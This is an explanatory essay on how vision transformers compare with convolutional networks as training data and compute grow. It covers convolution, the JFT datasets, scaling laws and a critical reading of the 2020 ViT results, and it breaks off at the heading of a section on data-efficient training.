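# Vision transformers and data scaling: what image-recognition results imply for AI capability trends

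## Convolutions, transformers and the measurement of scale

A vision transformer is a neural network that recognises images with an architecture first built for text. It came to prominence in 2020, when most image recognition ran on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. The result has become a standard example of the wider claim that an AI architecture with few assumptions about its data outperforms more specialised ones once data and compute are large enough. How far it supports that claim depends on what the researchers measured and how.

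### Image classification

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring category matches the label, so a network that ranks "beagle" second for a photograph of a beagle gets no credit. The usual test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images, so one percentage point is 500 images.

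The network computes the scores from the pixels through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in this computation are the network's weights, or parameters. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels.

### What a convolution assumes

Convolution is easiest to follow in one dimension. In a row of eight pixels, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, each 1 is white and each 0 is black. A filter with two weights, 1 and −1, starts over the first two pixels, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results, giving 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0. One pixel further along, the sum is 1×1 + (−1)×0 = 1. Sliding the filter to the end of the row gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. This filter detects edges. Its output is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 where neighbouring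 pixels are equal.

The example comes from *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. The chapter also shows that a program can learn the weights, so people don't have to choose them by hand. Starting from random weights and given only the input and the desired output, the program reached about 1.04 and −0.93 after ten updates. In a real network, the designer chooses the size of the filters and how they slide, and training sets the weights.

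If the dark stripe moves one pixel to the right, the row reads 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, the same response one place later. This property is called translation equivariance, meaning that the output shifts with the input. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) distinguishes it from invariance, where the output would stay the same. Equivariance is exact only for a filter applied at every position, and only away from the borders of the image. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) treats the idea that modern convolutional networks as a whole are equivariant as a misconception.

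The filter is also local, meaning that each output depends only on adjacent pixels. Stacking layers enlarges the area that each output depends on. With two layers of 2×2 filters, one output depends on a 3×3 block of the image, and with many layers it can depend on most of the image. The network can therefore combine information from distant parts of an image, but only in its later layers.

Both properties greatly reduce the number of weights. A 3×3 filter on a single-channel image has nine weights, however large the image is. A layer of 1,000 units with a separate weight for each pixel of a one-megapixel image would need a billion, according to *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* in Dive into Deep Learning.

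Locality and translation equivariance are inductive biases, meaning assumptions about the data that are built into a model's design and so don't have to be learned in training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a thought experiment in which the pixels of every image in a dataset are scrambled in the same random way and the network is then retrained. A network that connects every unit to every pixel reaches the same accuracy as before, because it never used the fact that some pixels are neighbours. Scrambling removes the local structure that a convolutional network relies on. The assumption mostly holds for ordinary photographs, so a convolutional network needs fewer examples to find useful patterns in them. It can become a restriction when there is enough data to learn something better.

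A transformer instead cuts the image into patches. In every layer, each patch draws on all the others, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Apart from the cutting, almost nothing in the design specifies which patches are next to each other, so the network has to learn spatial relations from examples.

### The datasets and the tests

Five image collections recur in the experiments.

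| Collection | Images | Multiple of ImageNet | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1 | public |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | about 11 | public |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | about 230 | Google only |
| JFT-3B | about 3 billion | about 2,300 | Google only |
| JFT-4B | about 4 billion | about 3,100 | Google only |

ImageNet-21k contains ImageNet and has about 21,000 categories. JFT differs from both in size, label quality and mix of subjects, so a comparison between ImageNet and JFT changes all three at once, and researchers outside Google cannot rerun it. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of JFT with 300 million images. An algorithm assigned these images 375 million labels from 18,291 categories, using web signals, links between pages and user feedback. About a fifth of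 the labels are wrong. For instance, tortoises get mixed up with tortoise-shell glasses. The categories are also very uneven, with more than two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

A dataset as large as JFT may also contain the test images. Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates in JFT for 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. Removing them raised the accuracy of their JFT-pretrained network from 79.2% to 79.3%, so leakage does not explain the gain in that experiment.

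Most of these experiments pretrain a network on a large image collection, such as JFT, and then adapt it to a smaller task rather than testing it on JFT labels. In fine-tuning, researchers replace the layer that produced scores for the old categories with one for the new categories, then continue training the whole network on the new task. ImageNet can therefore be the pretraining data in one experiment and the target task in another.

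Few-shot linear evaluation takes less compute than fine-tuning and is a stricter test. Researchers freeze the pretrained network and use it only to turn each image into a list of numbers. They then fit a linear classifier from those lists to the categories, using a few labelled images per category. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this by regularised least squares, which has an exact solution and needs no further training run. Fine-tuning can repair weaknesses left over from pretraining because it can change every weight, whereas few-shot evaluation leaves them in place. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable, even when both are called ImageNet accuracy.

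An epoch is one full pass through the training data. In the vision transformer experiments, models trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs, or about 390 million image presentations. Most models trained on JFT-300M for 7 epochs, or about 2.1 billion presentations. So "more data" can mean more distinct images or more images processed, counting repeats, and the compute needed for training depends on the number processed.

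### Counting compute

The most portable unit of compute is the arithmetic operation, a single multiplication or addition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the cost of training a transformer at about six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six produce the prediction, one multiplication and one addition. The other four go into working out how each weight should change. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens processed, the total compute is

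$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For images the constant differs, but the proportionality holds as long as every image costs the same number of operations per parameter.

Papers on vision more often report chip-core-days, the number of processor cores multiplied by the days they ran. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained one vision transformer on ImageNet-21k for about 230 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips, which have two cores each. That is roughly eight cores for a month. The unit is close to what a laboratory pays for, but the amount of computation in a core-day depends on the chip and on how well the software uses it. Sun and colleagues ran 50 Nvidia K80 processors for about two months in 2017, some 3,000 processor-days, and that figure is a poor guide to how many operations they would have needed on other hardware.

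### Power laws

A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent, so that multiplying one by a given factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor. On a graph with logarithmic axes it is a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models fell with the amount of training data as

$$L(D) = (D_c/D)^{0.095},$$

where $D_c$ is a constant. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.095}$, or about 0.80. A second tenfold increase brings it to 0.65 of the original and a third to 0.52. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data. The exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Progress along such a curve is steady and very expensive.

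A formula of this kind, fitted to measurements, is called a scaling law. Many scaling laws include a constant for the error that would remain with unlimited scale. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving this constant out can shrink the estimated exponent to less than half its value.

Researchers are still studying why the curves follow power laws. One popular explanation is that the data already contain power laws, such as those in word frequencies and the spectra of natural images. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly wired network of nodes, data that contain no power laws. The loss still followed a power law, and an exponential curve fitted clearly worse. This makes it less surprising that text and images produce similar curves, though it gives no reason to expect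 the same exponents.

### Dividing compute between model and data

A laboratory with a fixed budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on much. Suppose compute is proportional to model size times data, $C = kND$, and suppose the best policy is to let both grow at the same rate, so that $D = rN$ for some fixed ratio $r$. Substituting $N = D/r$ gives $C = kD^2/r$, and therefore

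$$D = \sqrt{rC/k}.$$

Data and model size both grow as the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the data and ten times the parameters.

The first supposition is arithmetic. The second is an empirical matter, and it follows from the shape of the loss curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss as

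$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with one term that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data grow. Holding $ND$ fixed and minimising $L$ gives the condition $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$: at the optimum, a one per cent shift of budget from model to data gains exactly as much as it loses. Solving for the data yields $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If the two exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is one half. If they are not, the best ratio of data to parameters drifts as budgets grow, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) makes plain.

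Kaplan and colleagues had instead found that the best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$ and the data only as $C^{0.27}$, so most of any added compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models to check this. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each, giving smaller models more tokens so that total compute stayed the same. For each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and its minimum marked the best size. The best size grew as $C^{0.49}$ and the data as $C^{0.51}$. The other two methods gave data exponents of 0.50 and 0.54.

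Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule on one large run. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. They acknowledged that this compares only one pair of large runs, but the gap is wide.

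Later work attributed most of the disagreement to differences in method. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and identified three causes: leaving out the computation in the network's last layer, an overlong warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that did not suit every model size. With these corrected, their results agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from Hoffmann's formula, restricted it to the small models that Kaplan and colleagues used, left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and recovered an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. For language models, the evidence therefore better supports increasing model size and training data at roughly equal rates.

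Forecasts of data needs depend heavily on the exponent. If compute grows a millionfold, the square-root rule calls for 1,000 times the data, while Kaplan's exponent calls for about 42 times. The square-root rule minimises only the cost of training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train some models on far more data than the rule prescribes, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off for images but did not measure one.

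### Data scaling before the vision transformer

Convolutional networks had already shown gains from very large image collections. In 2017 Sun and colleagues pretrained a 101-layer convolutional network on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million JFT images and on all 300 million. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. In an earlier study, gains had leveled off at 100 million Flickr images. Sun and colleagues attributed the difference to that study's smaller networks and noisier labels.

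Sun and colleagues measured the logarithmic trend on object detection, where the network must also locate each object, and on segmentation, where it labels every pixel. People often cite the trend as a finding about ImageNet accuracy, but the paper reported only one comparison for ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy was 77.5% without JFT and 79.2% with it, a modest gain from more than 200 times as many images. On detection, JFT pretraining added 3 points for a 152-layer network, compared with 1.87 points for a 50-layer one.

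Four sample sizes spanning a factor of 30 are not enough to distinguish a logarithm from a shallow power law. The difference matters outside that range, because a logarithm eventually predicts accuracy above 100%. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of data. Each network trained for four epochs, so the one with 300 million images trained for 30 times as many steps as the one with 10 million. On the other hand, Sun and colleagues had tuned their training settings on about a million images, and searching for better ones was impractical, so they thought their results understated the value of data.

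Convolutional networks also improve with scale, so the 2020 comparison is about how fast each architecture improves and over what range. The crossover point shows that the two curves met somewhere between one million and 300 million images under particular training recipes. A forecaster needs to know the shape of the curves beyond the last measurement and whether it carries over to other data. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think it does. The paper fitted the same type of formula to language, vision and speech, and found that the exponents stayed the same when a dataset was re-encoded without losing information. But photographs are not a re-encoding of text, and a future system may differ from a 2020 image classifier in its data, training task and architecture all at once. It is therefore unclear whether the 2020 result predicts how such systems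 will respond to more data and compute, or only shows how two architectures compared on the datasets and budgets of the time.

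## The 2020 experiment that compared vision transformers with convolutional networks

Before 2020, researchers had usually applied attention to images alongside convolutions, or in specialised forms that ran inefficiently on the available chips. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead used the standard text transformer with as few changes as possible. The resulting network's accuracy at different dataset sizes gives some indication of how far data can make up for a lack of built-in assumptions about images.

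### From pixels to a label

The input is a 224 × 224 pixel colour image, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The model cuts it into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. A patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the model puts in one list. It multiplies each list by the same matrix of learned weights to get a vector of length $D$ for each patch. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models, $D$ is also 768. It is 1,024 in ViT-Large and 1,280 in ViT-Huge.

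Next the model adds a position embedding to each patch vector. This is another vector of length $D$, with a separate one for each place in the grid, and training sets its values. The model also puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and serves to collect information for the final answer. If $x_1, \dots, x_{196}$ are the flattened patches, $E$ is the projection matrix and $E_{pos}$ holds the position embeddings, the transformer receives

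$$z_0 = [x_{class};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{pos},$$

a sequence of 197 vectors.

This sequence passes through 12 layers in ViT-Base, 24 in ViT-Large and 32 in ViT-Huge. In each layer, self-attention first moves information between patches, and then a small two-layer network processes each vector separately, using the same weights for all of them. After each of these two steps, the model adds the step's output to its input, so the step only has to compute a correction.

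Self-attention starts by multiplying each vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for patch $i$. The weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}.$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the queries and keys, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing with that length. The new vector for patch $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. Suppose there are only three patches and the scaled products for the first one are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first patch's new vector is mostly its own value with some of the second patch's mixed in. Every layer of ViT-Base runs 12 of these computations in parallel, called attention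 heads, each with its own matrices and $D_h = 64$.

The model uses patches because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the sequence length. Each head computes about 39,000 weights for 197 vectors, but it would compute 2.5 billion if each of the image's 50,176 pixels had its own vector.

After the last layer, a small classifier converts the class token's vector into one score per category, and the model's answer is the category with the highest score. Kaplan and colleagues estimated training compute for text models at six operations per parameter per token, and that estimate works well here too. For 86 million parameters, 197 vectors per image and seven epochs of JFT-300M, it gives about 215 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations), close to the 224 that Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported.

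Each model's name gives its size and patch width, so ViT-B/16 is the Base model with 16-pixel patches. ViT-B/32 has 49 patches per image and needs about a quarter as much compute as ViT-B/16.

### Spatial assumptions in the design

Cutting an image into patches already assumes some locality. The 256 pixels of a patch enter the network together, while pixels in different patches can affect each other only through attention. Every patch also passes through the same projection matrix, which is a form of weight sharing, as in a convolution. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) concluded in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* that the vision transformer drops the convolutional network's hierarchy of scales but keeps weaker versions of locality and equivariance.

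In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) tested how rearranging pixels affects a network that has the same patches as a vision transformer but no attention. Mixer instead combines information across patches with learned weights that do not depend on the image. The researchers trained it on JFT-300M after reordering the patches and shuffling the pixels inside each patch, in the same way for every image. Its accuracy did not change, while a convolutional network lost a lot of accuracy. When they scrambled pixels across the whole image, Mixer's accuracy dropped by about 45% and the convolutional network's by about 75%, showing that Mixer still depended on each patch containing neighbouring pixels, even without convolutions.

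Fine-tuning usually runs at a higher resolution than pretraining. An image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 patches of the standard size, but the pretrained model has position embeddings for only 196. The researchers therefore interpolate between neighbouring embeddings on the patch grid, which again builds the image's two-dimensional structure into the model.

A vision transformer has to learn during training how the patches of an image are arranged. Attention does not account for position, so without position embeddings the model would give the same answer however the patches were ordered. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 without these embeddings, and it still reached 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet with five labelled images per category. Adding them raised the score to 64.2%. A version with separate row and column embeddings scored 64.0%, so giving the model the grid structure in advance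 did not help. The researchers suspected that a 14 × 14 grid is small enough to learn easily.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) proved in *On the Relationship Between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that a self-attention layer with enough heads can express any convolutional layer. The data requirement therefore depends less on what a transformer can represent than on what it learns from a given number of examples.

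### What the trained models had learned

The model learned from the training images how the patches were arranged in a grid. After training, nearby patches had more similar position embeddings than distant ones, and patches in the same row or column also had similar embeddings.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers, some attention heads drew on most of the image while others drew mostly on nearby patches. Attention distance increased in deeper layers. The local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, where a convolutional network processes the image before the transformer. This suggests that local heads serve a similar function to early convolutional layers.

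The training data partly determines whether such heads appear. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) repeated the measurement on 5,000 images. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had local heads in their lower layers after pretraining on JFT-300M, but not after training on ImageNet alone, when they were also much less accurate. The researchers took this as a sign that good performance depends on using local information early. The evidence is a correlation, since a model that overfits may differ from a good one in many other ways.

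The training recipe, as well as dataset size, affects how local attention becomes. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a vision transformer with 2.4 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which are very small pictures in 100 categories. They measured attention distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. The most local head in the early layers had a distance of 0.316 under a basic recipe and 0.008 under a modern one. The change came from CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so that the model often has to classify from part of an object. Every version with CutMix had a head at 0.024 or below, while no version without it had one below 0.21. In *ConViT* (2021), plain attention layers also became more local during training. Local attention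 can therefore emerge from far fewer than 300 million images, at least in a small model with suitable training.

### Pretraining on three datasets

In the paper's first data experiment, the researchers pretrained the models on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. For the two smaller datasets, they tuned three settings that limit overfitting: weight decay, which keeps weights small; dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network; and label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

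Their main convolutional baseline was ResNet152x4, from *Big Transfer (BiT)* by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019). ResNet is a widely used design from 2015 in which each block of convolutions adds its output to its input. This version has 152 layers, each four times the usual width, and 928 million parameters. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 | ResNet152x4 |
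| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 73.38 | 77.91 | 76.53 | – | 81.30 |
| ImageNet-21k | 81.28 | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 | 85.39 |
| JFT-300M | 80.73 | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 | 87.54 |

With ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 did worse than the smaller ViT-B/16, and both were well behind the ResNet. *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* (Houlsby and Weissenborn, 2020) reports 85.8% for the best convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, which is even further ahead of the two transformers. With ImageNet-21k, the large transformers roughly matched the ResNet. ViT-H/14 was clearly better than ViT-L/16, and ViT-L/16 clearly better than ViT-B/16, only with JFT-300M.

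The Base models gained almost nothing from the step to JFT, and ViT-B/32 lost half a point. Kolesnikov and colleagues found a similar effect in convolutional networks. A plain ResNet-50 could do worse after pretraining on JFT than on ImageNet-21k, and they warned that anyone testing only that network might conclude that more data does not help. In both architectures, a larger dataset helped only when the model was large enough.

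The rows differ in length of training as well as in labels and subjects. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) counts about 1.26 billion image presentations in the 90-epoch ImageNet-21k runs. ViT-L/16 processed about 4.2 billion in its 14 epochs on JFT. After 7 epochs it scored 86.30%, so 0.8 points of its 2.0-point gain over ImageNet-21k came from seeing the same JFT images more often.

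The ranking also depends on the test. Pretrained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images and then fine-tuned, ViT-B/16 scored 98.13% on CIFAR-10 and 87.13% on CIFAR-100, against 97.51% and 86.21% for ResNet152x4. The transformer had an advantage in resolution, because the researchers enlarged the small CIFAR images to 384 pixels for it, while the ResNet's recipe used 128-pixel crops. Still, a single figure for the data a vision transformer needs to overtake a convolutional network is incomplete without the task it refers to.

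### Random subsets of JFT

To vary only the number of images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models on the full JFT set and on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images, keeping the labels and mix of subjects the same. They used the same training settings throughout, added no regularisation for the smaller subsets, and kept the best validation score from each run. They measured performance by few-shot linear accuracy on ImageNet.

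"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared transformers with convolutional networks (ResNets) that needed similar amounts of compute. ViT-B/32, a transformer that runs slightly faster than ResNet50, was much less accurate than ResNet50 when both were trained on 9 million images, but more accurate when they were trained on 90 million or more. The same reversal occurred between ViT-L/16 and ResNet152x2. The transformers overfitted more on small subsets of the data, while the ResNets' accuracy levelled off sooner as the data grew.

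Tolstikhin and colleagues repeated the test with Mixer, vision transformers and a ResNet. They trained for 233 epochs on the smallest subset and for 70, 23 and 7 on the larger ones, so every model processed about 2.1 billion images. This kept compute constant and changed only how often each image recurred. Mixer overfitted strongly on the smallest subset, and the ResNet less so. As the data grew, Mixer improved faster than both the ResNet and the vision transformer. Since Mixer has no attention, the reversal can't be specific to attention. It appears to come from leaving out convolutions, or from something else that Mixer and the vision transformer have in common.

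The models also differ in their number of parameters. ResNet-50 has about 26 million, while ViT-Base has 86 million for a similar amount of computation. A model with more parameters can overfit more on a small dataset and benefit more from a large one. The subset experiment can't separate this effect from that of convolution's spatial assumptions, because the weight sharing that builds in those assumptions also keeps the parameter count low.

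The researchers did not add regularisation because they wanted to measure the models' intrinsic properties without its effect. But no single setting is neutral between two architectures. The JFT runs used no dropout, which at 9 million images does more harm to a model that overfits easily. In the ImageNet-21k runs, which used dropout and 14 million images, ViT-B/32 reached 81.28% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, higher than its score after training on all of JFT. ImageNet-21k includes the ImageNet images and categories, which helps on this test, and fine-tuning is a more forgiving test than few-shot evaluation. Even so, the poor result at 9 million images is hard to interpret as a fixed limit of the architecture at about that dataset size.

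### Accuracy for equal compute

In the third experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues varied compute and kept data plentiful. They pretrained seven ResNets, six vision transformers and five hybrids on the full JFT-300M for 7 or 14 epochs, then fine-tuned each on several tasks. They trained the ResNets with the same optimiser (the rule for updating weights) as the transformers, Adam. It gave slightly better average results than SGD, the conventional choice for ResNets, although ResNet50 scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet with Adam.

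They concluded that vision transformers needed roughly two to four times less compute for the same average accuracy over five datasets. Averaging their results for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Pets and Flowers gives these close matches:

| Vision transformer | ExaFLOPs | Average | ResNet | ExaFLOPs | Average | Ratio of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32, 7 epochs | 55 | 92.5% | ResNet152x1, 7 epochs | 141 | 92.4% | 2.6 |
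| ViT-B/16, 7 epochs | 224 | 94.1% | ResNet152x2, 7 epochs | 563 | 94.0% | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/16, 7 epochs | 783 | 95.1% | ResNet200x3, 14 epochs | 3,306 | 95.1% | 4.2 |

This comparison is better controlled than the one with published models, and the advantage it shows is large enough to matter to anyone paying for the training. The advantage is smaller on some individual tests. On ImageNet, ResNet200x3 scored 87.22%, and ViT-L/16 came within 0.1 points of that with a little under half the compute. ResNet152x1 beat ViT-B/32 on ImageNet by more than a point, and the transformer made up the difference on other tests, mainly Flowers.

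With ReaL, a cleaned-up set of labels for the ImageNet test images, most of the transformers' advantage disappears. ResNet152x2 scored 89.69% with 563 exaFLOPs of compute, and ViT-L/16 scored 89.43% with 783. At the top of the compute range, ResNet200x3 scored 90.15% with 3,306 and ViT-H/14 scored 90.36% with 4,262. The paper does not explain why the advantage depends so much on which labels are used. Part of the transformers' lead on the original labels may come from fitting quirks in how the dataset was labelled, but the results don't establish this.

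The hybrids, which put a ResNet in front of a transformer, showed that convolutions could still help at small compute budgets even when data was plentiful. With the full 303 million images available to all the models, a small ResNet followed by ViT-B/32 reached 84.90% on ImageNet using 106 exaFLOPs, while ViT-B/16 reached 84.15% using 224. The benefit disappeared among the large models, where ViT-L/16 scored 87.12% after 14 epochs both with and without the ResNet. The value of convolutions therefore depended on model size and compute as well as on data.

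### The comparison with BiT and Noisy Student

The best-known numbers in the paper compare its largest models with the strongest published convolutional networks.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ReaL labels | TPUv3 core-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | 88.55% | 90.72% | 2,500 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 87.76% | 90.54% | 680 |
| BiT-L | 928 million | 87.54% | 90.54% | 9,900 |
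| Noisy Student | 480 million | 88.4–88.5% | 90.55% | 12,300 |

ViT-H/14 classified about 500 more ImageNet test images correctly than BiT-L did and used a quarter of the training compute. It beat Noisy Student by around 0.1 percentage points, and its lead on the ReaL labels was less than 0.2 points, so the result is mainly a reduction in training compute.

BiT-L is the ResNet152x4 pretrained on JFT. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained it for 40 epochs with SGD, whereas ViT-H/14 trained for 14 epochs with Adam. Tolstikhin and colleagues pointed out that Adam tends to converge faster and that BiT-L also had a long schedule. They listed the Adam-trained ResNet200x3 at 1,780 core-days. Its accuracy of 87.22% is only 0.3 points below BiT-L's, though it used less than a fifth of the compute and was fine-tuned on smaller images. Much of the gap between BiT-L's 9,900 core-days and ViT-H/14's 2,500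 therefore comes from the training method. Under the same training recipe, ViT-L/16 reached nearly the same accuracy as ResNet200x3 in 650 core-days, so the architecture accounts for a factor of 2.7.

Noisy Student also uses labels differently. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, first trained a convolutional network, the teacher, on labelled ImageNet images. The teacher then assigned labels to JFT images, whose own labels the researchers ignored. A larger student network trained on both sets, with distorted images and other noise, and then became the next teacher. After filtering, the student's data contained 81 million distinct JFT images. The figure of 12,300 core-days matches a single student run of six days on 2,048 cores. The best model took three rounds, the last with an even larger share of unlabelled images, so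 it used more compute in total, and the published comparison understates how much less the transformer needed. But Noisy Student is a different training method, aimed specifically at ImageNet, so the compute it used is weak evidence about convolution itself.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledged that the training schedule, optimiser and weight decay may affect efficiency, and offered their own scaling study as the controlled comparison. When fine-tuned without weight averaging and the higher resolution of 518 pixels, ViT-H/14 scored 88.04%, below Noisy Student. Convolutional networks also improved, and Tolstikhin and colleagues' table already included a newer one, NFNet-F4+, which scored 89.2% using 1,860 core-days of training.

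### Whether scale "trumps inductive bias"

The paper's introduction states that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Houlsby and Weissenborn went a little further and wrote that models designed for images "may be unnecessary, or even sub-optimal". They suggested both that enough data can replace built-in assumptions about images and that those assumptions eventually limit a model's performance.

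The evidence for the first claim is good. With 300 million labelled images, transformers matched or beat ResNets in all three experiments. The trained models had also learned how the patches were arranged in a grid and developed attention heads that focused on nearby patches, though neither was built into the design. These results are not good evidence that locality is unimportant, since the successful models learned it. The design also made some assumptions about images, because it divided them into patches and applied the same weights to each patch.

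The second claim rests largely on the ResNets levelling off in the subset runs. ResNet50 is weak evidence because its small capacity limits what it can gain from JFT. ResNet152x2 also levelled off when Tolstikhin and colleagues repeated the experiment, and that result is harder to dismiss. But each run stopped after about 2.1 billion images, and Kolesnikov and colleagues had observed that a large ResNet on JFT can seem to make no progress after eight GPU-weeks yet show clear progress after eight GPU-months. Their largest ResNet gained more than two points when they moved from ImageNet-21k to a long JFT run. These results do not fit a ceiling imposed by convolution. The subset runs are better evidence that ResNets improve slowly under a short schedule.

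A recent result from medical imaging favours the original claim. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained both architectures on three-dimensional radiology scans. Enlarging the transformer from 205 to 674 million parameters improved it substantially, while enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million brought no consistent benefit. This evidence is independent and comes from very different images, but it concerns only model size, not how much data each architecture needs.

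Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence that fits neither claim well. They removed the locality in patches by treating every pixel as its own token. On CIFAR-100, with no pretraining, this transformer scored 86.4%, while one of the same size with 2 × 2 pixel patches scored 83.7%. If weaker spatial assumptions always required more data, the pixel version should have scored lower on a dataset this small. But it also processed four times as many tokens, so it had far more compute per image. When the researchers kept the number of tokens fixed and shrank the images to fit, the pixel version did worst. They still consider patches useful in practice because patches save so much computation.

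### What the crossover point measures

When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 and ResNet50 on random samples of JFT, with shared settings and no added regularisation, the transformer's few-shot accuracy on ImageNet overtook the ResNet's somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. A larger pair of models behaved the same way. These results support the fairly narrow conclusion that the ranking of two architectures can reverse as data grows, so a comparison at one dataset size is a poor guide to another.

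Later papers often treat these dataset sizes as a property of the architecture. *IBiT* (2025) states that vision transformers require 14 to 300 million images to outperform convolutional networks. *X-Distill* (2026), a paper on robot learning, says that vision transformers need massive datasets because they lack the biases built into convolutional networks. The figures of 14 million and 300 million are the sizes of the two larger pretraining datasets in the 2020 paper. None of the runs showed that either size was a threshold, and on the CIFAR tasks the transformer outperformed the convolutional network after pretraining on 1.3 million images.

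Anything that shifts either model's accuracy curve also shifts the crossover. Better regularisation lowers it by raising the transformer's accuracy on small datasets. A stronger convolutional network, or a longer training schedule for the same one, raises it and might push it out of the measured range. Pretraining on a task made from the images themselves, instead of on human or web-derived labels, could shift both curves. In the paper's one trial of this kind, ViT-B/16 scored about four points lower than with supervised pretraining. The range "between 9 and 90 million images" therefore describes two models trained with 2020 methods. It began to look dated within months, when other researchers trained competitive vision transformers on ImageNet alone.

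## Training vision transformers with few images

In December 2020, two months after the first vision transformer paper, researchers at Facebook AI trained the same architecture on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and it performed nearly as well as the best convolutional networks. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the design of ViT-B/16 and changed only the training. Their result is direct evidence on whether vision transformers need huge datasets because of their architecture or because of how people had trained them.

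### The same network with a new training recipe

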